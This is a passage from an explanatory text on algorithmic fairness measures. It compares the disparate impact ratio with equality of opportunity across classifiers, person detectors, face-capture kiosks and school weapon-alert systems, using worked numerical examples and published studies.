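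Some researchers divide one group's true-positive rate by another's instead of subtracting. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) reports this equal opportunity ratio, which has an ideal value of 1, for software that predicts which patients will leave opioid treatment early. None of these summaries measures how good the detector is, so a detector that finds 40% of every group gets a perfect score on all of them.

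Chance also inflates the summaries. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) examined several, including the largest difference and the variance, and found that all of them overestimate the true disparity when auditors calculate them from samples. Even if the true recalls are identical, the measured recalls will differ by chance, and that difference is included in the measured disparity.

### The objection about false positives

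Equality of opportunity places no limit on errors among people whose true label is negative. If Garg and colleagues' model approved 14 of the blue repayers, it would satisfy the criterion whether it approved none of the 20 blue defaulters or all of them. Such errors can do harm, as in the opioid study, where patients wrongly flagged as likely to leave treatment may face unnecessary interventions and negative perceptions.

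Equality of opportunity does not compare false-positive rates, but misses are sometimes much worse than false alarms, and *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) recommends the criterion for such cases. In other cases, an auditor can check false positives as well. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, reports the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' deaths, keeps the two rates separate. This seems better because a single figure hides which kind of error is unequal.

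An ordinary detector has no true negatives and therefore no false-positive rate, so an auditor can calculate only the half of equalized odds that compares recall, which is equality of opportunity. But a developer can shrink the recall gap by lowering the confidence threshold until the detector finds nearly everybody in every group, along with many objects that aren't people. A small recall gap therefore means little unless the auditor also reports the detector's overall precision.

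### The objection about different risks

True-positive rates can differ between groups even if the model treats people with the same risk identically. Suppose a hospital's software flags patients with more than a 50% risk of dying within six months, so that doctors can offer them palliative care, and its risk estimates are exactly right. In group A, 50 patients have a risk of 80% and 50 have a risk of 20%. In group B, 20 patients have a risk of 80% and 80 have a risk of 20%.

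| | Expected deaths | Deaths among flagged patients | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Group B | 16 + 16 = 32 | 16 | 0.50 |

The gap is 30 points, although patients with the same risk were treated the same. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same pattern with 20,000 people, accurate risk scores, and base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had the lower miss rate.

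Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem infra-marginality, and argue that equalizing error rates can harm the people it is meant to protect. To raise group B's TPR to 0.80, the hospital would have to flag 48 of its 80 low-risk patients, but none of the 50 patients in group A with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone.

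Hardt and colleagues would answer that the patients rated low-risk who died were not low-risk. The software could not tell them apart from the others, and a fair rule should make the institution bear the burden of that ignorance. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) likewise traces the lower TPRs of groups with lower base rates to uncertain prediction, and favours collecting better information about those groups. If the hospital knew exactly who would die, both TPRs would be 1. Better information therefore addresses both sides' concerns, but the disagreement remains where nobody can get it.

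*Assessing Algorithm Fairness Requires Adjustment for Risk Distribution Differences* (Hegarty, Linn and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adjusted TPR, which estimates what a group's TPR would be if its risks were distributed like those of a reference group. With group A as the reference, each high-risk patient in group B counts 2.5 times (50/20) and each low-risk patient 0.625 times (50/80). The 16 deaths among flagged patients then count as 40 and the 16 among unflagged patients as 10, so the adjusted TPR is 40/50, or 0.80, which matches group A's. If the software had instead given 10 of group B's 20 high-risk patients a score of 40%, it would have flagged only the other 10. The adjusted TPR would then be 0.40, and the gap from group A's 0.80 would come from the software.

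The adjustment cannot show why the risks differ, or whether the score uses information it shouldn't. Hardt and colleagues made a similar point about their own criterion with two imaginary cases. In one, the score combines a relevant fact, such as a driving record, with the applicant's race. In the other, it uses only a relevant fact, such as wealth, that differs by race. The scores, outcomes and groups have the same statistical relationship in both cases, so no test that uses only those three can tell the cases apart. People with equal scores also have equal risks in both cases, so the adjusted gap would be zero even where the score uses race directly. Hardt and colleagues accordingly describe their criterion as a way of "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness".

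Risk has no exact counterpart in pedestrian detection, because a person is either there or not, but difficulty plays a similar role. If children are more often small in the picture or half hidden by parked cars, the detector's recall may be lower for them even if it finds equally visible adults and children equally often. Adjusting for visibility would help an engineer find the cause of the gap, but the unadjusted gap still reflects the danger to children.

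### Why a detector can't easily use group thresholds

Hardt and colleagues' method needs both the score and the person's group to make each decision. A lender may have an applicant's group on file, but a detector has only pixels, and it must decide whether a candidate box contains a person before that person's group can be determined.

A developer could add a second program that guesses the skin tone in every candidate box and sets the threshold accordingly. But most boxes contain nobody, and the guess would be least reliable for dim, blurred or distant figures, whose scores are likely to lie near the threshold. The car would also be classifying passers-by according to their appearance. Auditors don't have to guess, because annotators have already labelled the people in the test images, so they can measure the gap even though the detector has no simple way to close it.

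The developer can still lower the threshold for everybody. Suppose a detector finds 90% of lighter-skinned and 80% of darker-skinned pedestrians at a threshold of 0.5, and 94% and 90% at 0.4. The gap falls from 10 points to 4, but every driver gets more false alarms. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when better features and more data are no longer an option. For a detector, more data would mean more training images of the people it misses.

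## Why the two criteria conflict in classification

For a classifier, the disparate impact ratio (DI) compares selection rates, while equality of opportunity compares true-positive rates (TPRs). A simple equation connecting the two rates shows why a classifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and what must be given up to do well on both.

### An equation for the selection rate

Everyone a classifier selects is either qualified, meaning that their true label is positive, or unqualified. The qualified people it selects make up a share of the group equal to the base rate times the TPR. The unqualified people it selects make up a share equal to the rest of the group times the false-positive rate (FPR). Adding these shares gives:

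selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

In the loan example by Garg and colleagues, two-thirds of the orange group would repay. The model approves 70% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would not. The equation gives 2/3 × 0.70 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.60, which matches the 36 of 60 orange applicants the model approves.

DI therefore depends on the base rate and the FPR as well as the TPR, so it can change while every group's TPR stays the same.

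### Equal true-positive rates, unequal selection

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs, and 500 of group A and 200 of group B are qualified. Hiring software selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified applicants in both groups. From group A it selects 400 qualified and 50 unqualified people, a rate of 0.45. From group B it selects 160 qualified and 80 unqualified people, a rate of 0.24. The TPR gap is 0, but DI is 0.24/0.45, or 0.53, well below the four-fifths threshold.

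The table compares this software with three alternatives for the same applicants. All four have a TPR gap of 0.

| Software | TPR in both groups | FPR in A | FPR in B | Selected from A | Selected from B | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 450 | 240 | 0.53 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Less accurate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted for parity | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 450 | 450 | 1 |

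The perfect software has the worst DI, and the less accurate software looks much better than the original. Garg and colleagues' algebra explains why. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, the equation for the selection rate reduces to:

difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates

The better a classifier separates qualified from unqualified people, the larger the first factor is, and the more the difference in base rates affects the difference in selection rates. For the original software, the difference in selection rates is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A coin toss would have a difference of 0 and a DI of 1. An engineer who measures only DI could therefore mistake a drop in accuracy for an improvement in fairness.

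The adjusted software reaches parity and keeps the TPRs equal, but it does this by selecting many more unqualified people from group B. The 450 people it selects from that group are 160 qualified applicants and 290 of the 800 unqualified ones, which gives an FPR of 0.36. Only 36% of those selected from group B are qualified, compared with 89% in group A.

Something similar happens with real credit scores. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the 2003 American data that Hardt and colleagues had analysed. They set thresholds to give every racial group the same approval rate. Among people who would fall behind on their payments, the share who got credit (the FPR) was then more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people.

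### Equal selection, unequal true-positive rates

The measures can also disagree when the groups are equally qualified. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group are qualified. The software has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 for group A, but a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.4 for group B. It selects 400 qualified and 50 unqualified people from group A, and 250 qualified and 200 unqualified people from group B. It selects 450 people from each group, so DI is 1, but the TPR gap is 0.3 because it rejects half of the qualified people in group B and a fifth of those in group A.

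DI misses this because it counts an unqualified person who gets the job as making up for a qualified person who doesn't. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) lists this exchange of false negatives for false positives among the drawbacks of demographic parity. It can happen without ill intent. Barocas and colleagues point out that a company that has mostly hired from one group will have more data about that group, and may therefore judge applicants from that group more accurately.

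### Which combinations are impossible

Demographic parity and equalized odds (equal TPRs and equal FPRs across groups) can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier's TPR equals its FPR. Under equalized odds, the difference in selection rates between two groups is the difference in their base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, and parity requires this product to be 0. If the TPR equals the FPR, the classifier selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is useless for telling them apart.

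Barocas and colleagues prove the same result for both scores and yes-or-no decisions, but only if the true label has two values. With three values, the conflict can disappear. Suppose an employer grades applicants as weak, fair or strong, and selects 10% of the weak, 50% of the fair and 90% of the strong applicants in each group. If group A is a quarter weak, half fair and a quarter strong, and group B is half weak and half strong, the employer selects 50% of each group.

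Demographic parity and equal TPRs are always arithmetically compatible, but satisfying both gives the group with the lower base rate a higher FPR. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. With a TPR of 0.8, a classifier selects 400 people from group A even if it selects no unqualified ones. To select 400 people from group B at the same TPR, it must include 240 who are unqualified, an FPR of 0.30. In general, the lowest possible FPR for the group with the lower base rate is the TPR times the difference in base rates, divided by the share of that group who are unqualified. If the base rates were 0.5 and 0.4, this minimum would be only 0.13.

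An employer might also want selected people from both groups to be equally likely to be qualified. This criterion, predictive parity, requires equal precision. Precision is the base rate times the TPR, divided by the selection rate, so if the base rates differ, two groups with the same TPR and selection rate have different precision. The employer can then have any two of equal selection rates, equal TPRs and equal precision, but not all three, unless the software selects no qualified people.

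If a classifier selects from two groups at the same rate and with the same precision, the groups' TPRs can still differ greatly. Garg and colleagues show that the ratio of the TPRs must then be the inverse of the ratio of the groups' base rates. In the hiring example, if the software selected all 200 qualified people from group B, it would have to select 200 of the 500 qualified people from group A, so the TPR would be 1 for group B and 0.4 for group A.

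### The impossibility theorems concern different criteria

Two well-known theorems are mainly about the conflict between equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for every group. Papers sometimes cite them as proof of a different conflict, between demographic parity and equalized odds.

They grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which makes the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because defendants it rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

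Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true at once, and that the second made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable. The reason is an equation that follows from the same counts as the selection rate:

FPR = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a tool had a precision of 0.65 and a TPR of 0.70 for both groups, its FPR would be 39% for Black defendants and 24% for white defendants.

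The title of Chouldechova's paper is likely to confuse readers, because "disparate impact" there means unequal penalties, not the ratio of selection rates. For example, if judges using the invented tool sentenced high-risk defendants to 12 months and low-risk ones to 2, Black defendants who never reoffend would get sentences averaging 1.5 months longer than those of white defendants who never reoffend. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside as suitable for hiring or admissions but hard to justify when predicting crime.

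Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% are truly positive.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in every group.

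For a classifier that gives only scores of 0 or 1, the two balance conditions are equivalent to equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

The hiring example illustrates the proof. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The balance conditions give unqualified people the same average score x in both groups, and qualified people the same average score y. Then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 in group A, and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2 in group B. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified person must score 0 and every qualified person 1.

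Neither theorem shows that DI conflicts with the TPR gap. Perfect prediction resolves the conflict in both theorems, so collecting better data is a sensible response to it. The conflict with demographic parity remains even with perfect prediction, since the perfect hiring software had the lowest DI.

In a brief separate comment on parity, Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if base rates differ, equal average scores across groups are incompatible with calibration, and also with the two balance conditions together. The second claim needs an exception for useless scores, because giving everybody the same score satisfies parity and both balance conditions, whatever the base rates are.

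### Whether to trust the labels

The arithmetic shows that an auditor often has to choose between the measures, but not which one to prefer. That choice depends largely on whether the recorded base rates are accurate.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish between the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability, and the measurements that stand in for them, such as test scores. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so the decision-maker must make assumptions about them. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are essentially accurate. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups have nearly the same distribution of the underlying qualities, so large differences in the measurements come from a biased process. People can also adopt the second assumption as a policy,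 for example if they think applicants should not lose out because their local school was bad.

Friedler and colleagues associate demographic parity and the four-fifths rule with the assumption that "we're all equal". They prove that under this assumption, giving groups similar outcomes prevents discrimination. But if the measurements are accurate and the groups really differ, the same policy is unfair to the better-qualified group. They do not discuss equality of opportunity, but it fits better with the assumption that the measurements are accurate, since it treats the recorded label as the truth.

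In the hiring example, if the records are correct, a DI of 0.53 reflects a real difference in qualifications, and the software selects qualified people from both groups at the same rate. But suppose that 500 people in group B are qualified and the records wrongly list 300 of them as unqualified. The software selects 10% of the people listed as unqualified, so it would find about 30 of the 300, along with 160 of the other 200. Its real TPR for group B would be 190/500, or 0.38, against 0.80 for group A. The measured TPR gap would still be 0, so only DI would indicate a problem.

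*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that if the underlying qualities are unknowable, the conclusion that the measurements distort them depends on assumptions nobody can check. This is a good reason not to present "we're all equal" as a finding. We still have to assume something about the labels, but evidence can sometimes help us choose the assumption. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for Black test-takers, which makes the scores a doubtful measure of their ability.

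Barocas and colleagues defend equal error rates much as Hardt and colleagues do, as a way to push institutions to collect better data. They accept that the label may reflect past injustice. But they argue that this is an objection to training any model on it, and that it may be right to stop using such a model if people cannot agree on an adequate label. Requiring parity would not solve the problem, because the model would still use the bad label to decide whom to select within each group.

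Souverain and Égré (2024), in *Fairness Interventions in Classification*, suggest comparing selection rates to detect a possible problem, then using equalized odds to guide the correction. They test this on American census data from 1994 with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Only 4% of people under 29 earned that much, compared with 24% of those aged roughly 29 to 37. To reach parity by raising the younger group's rate to 24%, the model would have to label about 2,700 of the group's 11,295 members as high earners, although only 453 of them were. Comparing selection rates is still useful because it prompts the user to look for the cause of the difference, which in this case is mostly that people tend to earn more as they get older.

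### How much of the conflict remains if near-equality is enough

The impossibility theorems are less restrictive in practice if small differences are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but this leaves open how close to equal or perfect they must be.

*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counted the combinations of FPR, miss rate and precision that two groups could have, using steps of one percentage point. There were 3,640 combinations under exact equality, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 when differences of up to 10 points were allowed. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

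They then searched five real data sets for a list of people to select that kept all three differences small. For predicting results on a Ukrainian mathematics exam, such a list existed at every length they tried for girls and boys, whose base rates were nearly identical. For the German exam, none existed for rural and urban students, whose base rates were 27% and 9%. None existed for girls and boys on the Ukrainian language exam either, although the base rates were closer, at 4% and 11%. So when the outcome is rare, even a small difference in base rates can mean that no such list exists.

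The search program in these experiments used every person's true outcome to choose the list, whereas a real model has to predict those outcomes. The results prove that a fair selection exists, but not that anyone could find it before the outcomes are known.

In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett study the same conflict and show that if a person's group can be determined from the data, developers can trade a little calibration for slightly more equal error rates along a continuous curve. They leave out demographic parity because they consider it usually too restrictive.

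Allowing some tolerance in DI and the TPR gap also reduces the conflict. Suppose the employer in the original hiring example accepts a DI as low as 0.8 and a TPR gap of up to 0.05. The software then needs to select only 360 people from group B. If 170 of them are qualified, the FPR is 0.24 instead of the 0.36 that exact equality required, though this is still more than twice the rate in group A. If the base rate in group B were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the original software would already have a DI of 0.84.

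An example from Garg and colleagues shows that whether a model comes close to meeting both criteria can depend on the threshold. Their two groups of 100 people have base rates of 56% and 51%, and the scores are equally accurate for both. At a threshold of 0.49, the model selects 60 people from each group, so DI is 1, and the TPRs are 0.71 and 0.69. At a threshold of 0.55, it selects 40 people from one group and 20 from the other, so DI falls to 0.5, and the TPRs are 0.54 and 0.29.

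Whether it is worth satisfying both criteria depends on how a false positive affects people. Bell and colleagues describe a school that uses software to find students likely to fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. The school may want to help equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged students, and to miss the same share of struggling students in each group. With the numbers from the hiring example, the school would tutor 210 more students in group B who would have passed anyway, which costs money but does them little harm. If a bank did the same with loans, 210 more people in group B would get loans they could not repay.

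## What counts as the favourable outcome when a detector looks at people

The disparate impact ratio (DI) and the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap are both defined over a list of cases, such as job or loan applicants, each of which a model accepts or rejects. A person detector starts from an image, and most of what it has to reject is background such as pavement, wall and sky. An auditor applying these measures to a detector therefore has to decide what goes on the list, and whether being detected is good or bad for the person in the image.

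### Where the false positives go

A detector has no false-positive rate because nobody can count its true negatives, the empty regions where it correctly drew no box. Pathiraja and colleagues call true negatives "not a valid metric" in detection.

An auditor could make the number of possible boxes finite by admitting only those whose edges lie on whole pixels. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 42 billion such boxes. If the detector draws 5 false boxes, its FPR is about one in 8 billion, and if it draws 500, its FPR is one in 84 million. Both figures round to zero, although 500 false pedestrians would make the detector unusable in a car. Counting only the detector's own candidate boxes doesn't help much, because the FPR then depends on how many candidates the detector produces. One branch of YOLO26 produces 8,400 per image, so 5 false boxes would give an FPR of 0.06%. In a design with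 300 candidates, the same 5 mistakes would give 1.7%.

Even a usable count of false detections would not show how these errors are distributed across groups, because a box drawn where there is no person has no group to be assigned to. Gustafson and colleagues chose recall for FACET for this reason, though they add that when a photograph contains only one person, it might make sense to assign that person's attributes to the false detection.

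Pathiraja and colleagues also wanted to measure precision for each group, because false boxes can make a car brake suddenly and cause an accident. They kept only the FACET photographs in which every annotated person had the same skin-tone label, so that any false box could be attributed to that group. They also used a driving simulator, CARLA, and put only one type of pedestrian in the town for each run.

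The simulator changes the pedestrians but keeps the streets the same, so it gives a cleaner comparison than real photographs, where the background changes too. Suppose a collection shows lighter-skinned people mostly in offices and darker-skinned people mostly at street markets, where mannequins and hanging coats produce four times as many false boxes. Precision would be lower for the darker-skinned group even though the detector treated everyone the same. A false pedestrian detection endangers the car's passengers and the driver behind, none of whom appear in the image.

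### A list on which everyone is a positive

The usual way out is to take the annotated people as the list. Every one of them really is a person, so the base rate is 1 in every group, and there is nobody left over to produce an FPR. The equation for the selection rate shrinks to one term:

selection rate = 1 × TPR + 0 × FPR = TPR

A group's selection rate is then its recall, and disparate impact is the lowest group recall divided by the highest. If a detector finds 90% of lighter-skinned and 72% of darker-skinned pedestrians, disparate impact is 0.80 and the true positive rate gap is 18 percentage points.

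The conflict in classification came from differences in base rates and FPRs, so it can't arise on such a list, where DI is 1 exactly when the gap is 0. The measures can still differ in how they rank two detectors that fall short of parity, because DI is the ratio of the recalls and the gap is their difference.

This simplification removes DI's main advantage, that an auditor can calculate it without true labels. Recall-based DI depends on the annotations as much as the TPR gap does. In the earlier example of the street at dusk, where the annotators overlooked 20 of the people the detector missed, the true DI is 0.80, but the DI calculated from the annotations is 0.99.

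The auditor, not the mathematics, determines whether being found counts as the favourable outcome. *RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025), a paper on federated learning, reports both measures for several detectors on FACET. It defines the TPR gap in the usual way, and DI as a ratio of "favorable outcome rates" between the most and least advantaged groups. For a pedestrian, the natural reading of a favourable outcome is being found. But the phrase could also refer to the share of people the detector finds with high confidence, or the number of boxes per image, and neither is the same as recall.

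### When the detector has to choose between people

Base rates matter again when a detector has to select some people and not others. An open-vocabulary detector, for example, looks for whatever description the user types, such as "nurse" or "person with a weapon". Everyone in the picture either is or isn't a nurse, so the detector makes a decision about each person, and true negatives can be counted for each group.

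Suppose a set of pictures shows 1,000 women, 200 of whom are nurses, and 1,000 men, 50 of whom are nurses. In both groups, the detector labels 80% of the nurses and 5% of everyone else as nurses.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nurses | 200 | 50 |
| Nurses with the label "nurse" | 160 | 40 |
| Others with the label "nurse" | 40 | 47.5 on average |
| Share with the label "nurse" | 20% | 8.75% |

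The detector satisfies equalized odds, so its TPR gap is 0, but its DI is 0.0875/0.20, or 0.44. A detector that made no mistakes would label 200 women and 50 men, for a DI of 0.25. To reach 0.8 without changing its labels for women or male nurses, the detector would have to label 120 of the 950 men who aren't nurses, more than twice as many as before. That would be hard to justify in software that opens a staff door. In a picture-search tool, a more even mix could be reasonable, since a page full of women might reinforce a stereotype, but it would be better to choose among the correct pictures than to add wrong ones.

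The base rates in this example are invented, but FACET has the same kind of imbalance. Its annotators labelled as nurses roughly 5% of the people with a more stereotypically female appearance and 1% of those with a more stereotypically male one, so a perfect nurse detector would have a DI of about 0.2. Gustafson and colleagues searched captions for each occupation and looked for more pictures of the rare occupations, so the proportions partly reflect the search and don't describe hospitals. A DI for "nurse" from one test set is therefore hard to compare with a DI from another. Recall is less sensitive to the mix, because adding pictures of female nurses doesn't in itself change the share of them that the detector finds.

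The labels also become less certain, because annotators have to guess from clothing and surroundings whether somebody is a nurse. FACET's annotators could add a second class for somebody in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse. If they still tended to label women in scrubs "nurse" and men in scrubs "doctor", a detector that did the same would score well for both women and men. An auditor of such a detector has the same reasons to distrust the labels as an auditor of hiring software.

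Recall alone can also mislead when people can be wrongly selected. Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on photographs containing one annotated person. CLIP recognised female-presenting retailers 17 points more often than male-presenting ones, but its true-negative rate for "retailer" was 3.8 points lower for women. The team takes the lower rate as a sign that CLIP over-predicts the label for women. Some of their apparent advantage in recall may come from this over-prediction.

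Gustafson and colleagues measured only recall when they tested Detic, an open-vocabulary detector. They set no confidence threshold and let Detic give several classes to one box, so a detector that labelled everyone in scrubs as both a doctor and a nurse would generally lose no recall.

### Other things an auditor could count

An auditor who has no ground-truth boxes might compare the average number of predicted boxes per image between pictures of one group and pictures of another. The result depends on the photographs as much as on the detector. If pictures of lighter-skinned people contain three people on average and pictures of darker-skinned people contain two, a perfect detector has a disparate impact ratio of 0.67. Duplicate boxes and boxes with no person in them also count in a group's favour. The detector could raise the ratio to 1 by drawing a second box around half of the darker-skinned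 people, although the extra boxes would not help them.

Another option is to ask only whether a frame contains anybody, which is enough for some security cameras. Empty frames can be counted, so the detector has an FPR again. But empty frames don't belong to any skin-tone group, so the auditor has one FPR for everybody and can compare only recall between groups. Scoring by frame also hides some missed people when a frame contains several. If 100 frames each show an adult and a child, and the detector finds the adult in 95 of them and the child in 70 of those 95, it gets 95 frames right, and 25 of the 30 missed children don't affect the score. The score also depends on which frames are included. For their tests in CARLA, Wasif and colleagues kept only frames with at least one pedestrian. On a set like that, the base rate is 1 for frames as well as for people, and a detector that put a box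 in every frame would have a perfect frame-level score.

False alarms can affect one group more than another because of where they happen. Suppose school A has 800 Black and 200 white students and 30 false alarms a year, while school B has 200 Black and 800 white students and 10 false alarms. If each alarm falls on a random student, the yearly risk is 3% at A and 1% at B, which averages 2.6% for Black students and 1.4% for white students. The reason may be only that A has three times as many cameras, but its students still face the extra alarms. This calculation can't show whether the software flags Black and white students equally often within a school.

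The auditor could also ignore the boxes and measure whether the car brakes in time, since that is what matters to a pedestrian and a box does not guarantee it. Pathiraja and colleagues cite a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car's software classified a person as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. An evaluator who scored only the position of the boxes might have counted that person as found. On a test track or in a simulator, an auditor can put people from each group in the car's path and compare how often it stops. The car should stop for everyone in that test, so the base rate is again 1.

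### A missed face at a kiosk

When a car is approaching, people clearly benefit from being detected, and the group with the lower recall is worse off on both measures. The stakes are lower at a kiosk that photographs travellers to check their identity. If the camera fails to capture a face, staff have to do the check by hand, which is inconvenient and can introduce errors.

Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (2025), tested two kiosks that were already in limited use and about to be deployed more widely. Each of 624 volunteers used both. System A failed to get an acceptable picture of 2 people (0.32%), and System B failed with 44 (7.05%). The team asked the volunteers their race and measured their skin lightness at both temples with a colour meter, which avoids having to guess skin tone from photographs.

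Everybody who stood in front of the kiosk had a face, so the base rate is 1, and the share of successful captures plays the part of recall. It isn't quite the detector's recall, because a picture also had to pass a quality check. The team's failure rates for System B give these results:

| Groups | Failure rates | DI for captures | Gap in captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black volunteers | 4.02% and 9.40% | 0.94 | 5.4 points |
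| Best and worst bands of skin lightness | 0% and 17.74% | 0.82 | 17.7 points |

Both ratios clear the four-fifths threshold, although the kiosk failed for more than one in six people in the darkest band, where it did worst, and for nobody in the band where it did best. If the auditor counts manual checks instead of captures, Black volunteers needed one 2.3 times as often as white volunteers. This may be the better comparison for a convenience, since travellers notice the exceptions and not the routine successes.

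The raw rates mix several causes, because people with darker skin may also differ in age or be more likely to wear a head covering. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to separate these factors. Skin lightness predicted System B's failures better than race did. With the other factors held equal, the estimated failure rate was 8.03% for the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% for the lightest. Glasses, head coverings and older age also made failure more likely. The team notes that staff can ask people to take off glasses and head coverings, though this asks much more of somebody who covers their head for religious reasons.

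System B used the Haar cascade, an old face detector that comes free with the OpenCV software library. To find out whether it was the cause, the team ran it on the pictures from System A. It missed 8.36% of the faces, and the modelled miss rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. A newer detector based on a neural network missed no faces in the same pictures. On posed photographs against a grey background, the old detector missed only 0.32%, so a developer who tested it on such pictures would have seen hardly any failures and would have been unlikely to notice a gap between groups.

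### When being found is the burden

Suppose a police force installs the detector that finds 90% of lighter-skinned and 72% of darker-skinned people on surveillance cameras. For somebody who would rather not be watched, the favourable outcome is to be missed, which happens to 10% of lighter-skinned and 28% of darker-skinned people. Counting misses as favourable lowers the same detector's DI from 0.80 to 0.36 and makes lighter-skinned people the worse-off group. The gap is still 18 points, but in the other direction. If the police use the same cameras to look for a lost child, being found is the favourable outcome again.

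Weapon alerts are a more extreme case, because the base rate of armed people on camera is close to 0. The share of a group that the software flags is therefore nearly equal to that group's FPR. The TPR gap is the difference in how often the software catches armed people from each group. It matters mainly to the people around those who are armed, and with so few armed people, a school could hardly measure it. To apply equality of opportunity to the students being watched, an auditor has to treat being unarmed as the positive label and being left alone as the positive decision, as with the parolees who don't reoffend.

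Even then, both measures can make a serious imbalance look trivial. If the software flags 20 of 1,000 unarmed Black students in a year and 5 of 1,000 unarmed white students, then 98% of the Black students and 99.5% of the white students are not flagged. DI is 0.98 and the equality of opportunity gap is 1.5 points, although a Black student is four times as likely to be flagged. When the burden is this rare, an auditor should also report the ratio of the alert rates.

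A false alert can seriously harm the person flagged. On October 20, 2025, a weapon-detection system called Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a Black student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, who was holding a bag of chips. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

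The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reports that the state's inspector general for education investigated Omnilert after complaints that the software targets disadvantaged students and students of colour. The inspector general concluded that it "did not show any bias", because it responds to moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is weak, since nobody has suggested that the Haar cascade considers race either, and the kiosk that relied on it still failed with Black volunteers more than twice as often as with white ones. The doctrine of disparate impact covers such unequal outcomes even when a system does not consider race.

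To settle the question, an auditor would need to know how many unarmed students of each race the cameras viewed and how many of them the software flagged. The Banner reported only overall figures: 9,500 cameras, thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of those alerts serious enough to involve the police. The state is running a two-year study of weapon detection in its public middle and high schools. But according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), the published reports will omit information about individual schools, so outsiders won't be able to use them to estimate group rates from each school's enrolment.

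Alert rates by race would still leave out the principal's decision to alert the authorities. Allen's grandfather asked whether the principal would have done the same if Allen and the teammates sitting nearby had been white. The software had no part in that decision, and the safety staff had already cancelled the alert. To answer his question, an auditor would have to compare how often each group's alerts end with police at the school.

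## When both measures are computed from recall: a ratio against a difference

On a test set that contains only annotated people, the disparate impact ratio (DI) and the true-positive-rate (TPR) gap both come from the highest and lowest group recall. They can still rank two detectors in opposite order by distance from parity, mainly when one has much higher recall than the other.

### How the two numbers are related

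Let H be the highest group recall and L the lowest. DI is L/H, so its distance from 1 is:

|1 − DI| = 1 − L/H = (H − L)/H = TPR gap / H

Wasif and colleagues define both measures this way, and count a correct detection of a person as the favourable outcome.

Recall can't exceed 1, so dividing the gap by H never makes it smaller. |1 − DI| is therefore at least as large as the gap, and a paper that reports a smaller value has made a mistake or used other definitions. How much larger it is depends on H alone. The detectors in this table all have the same gap:

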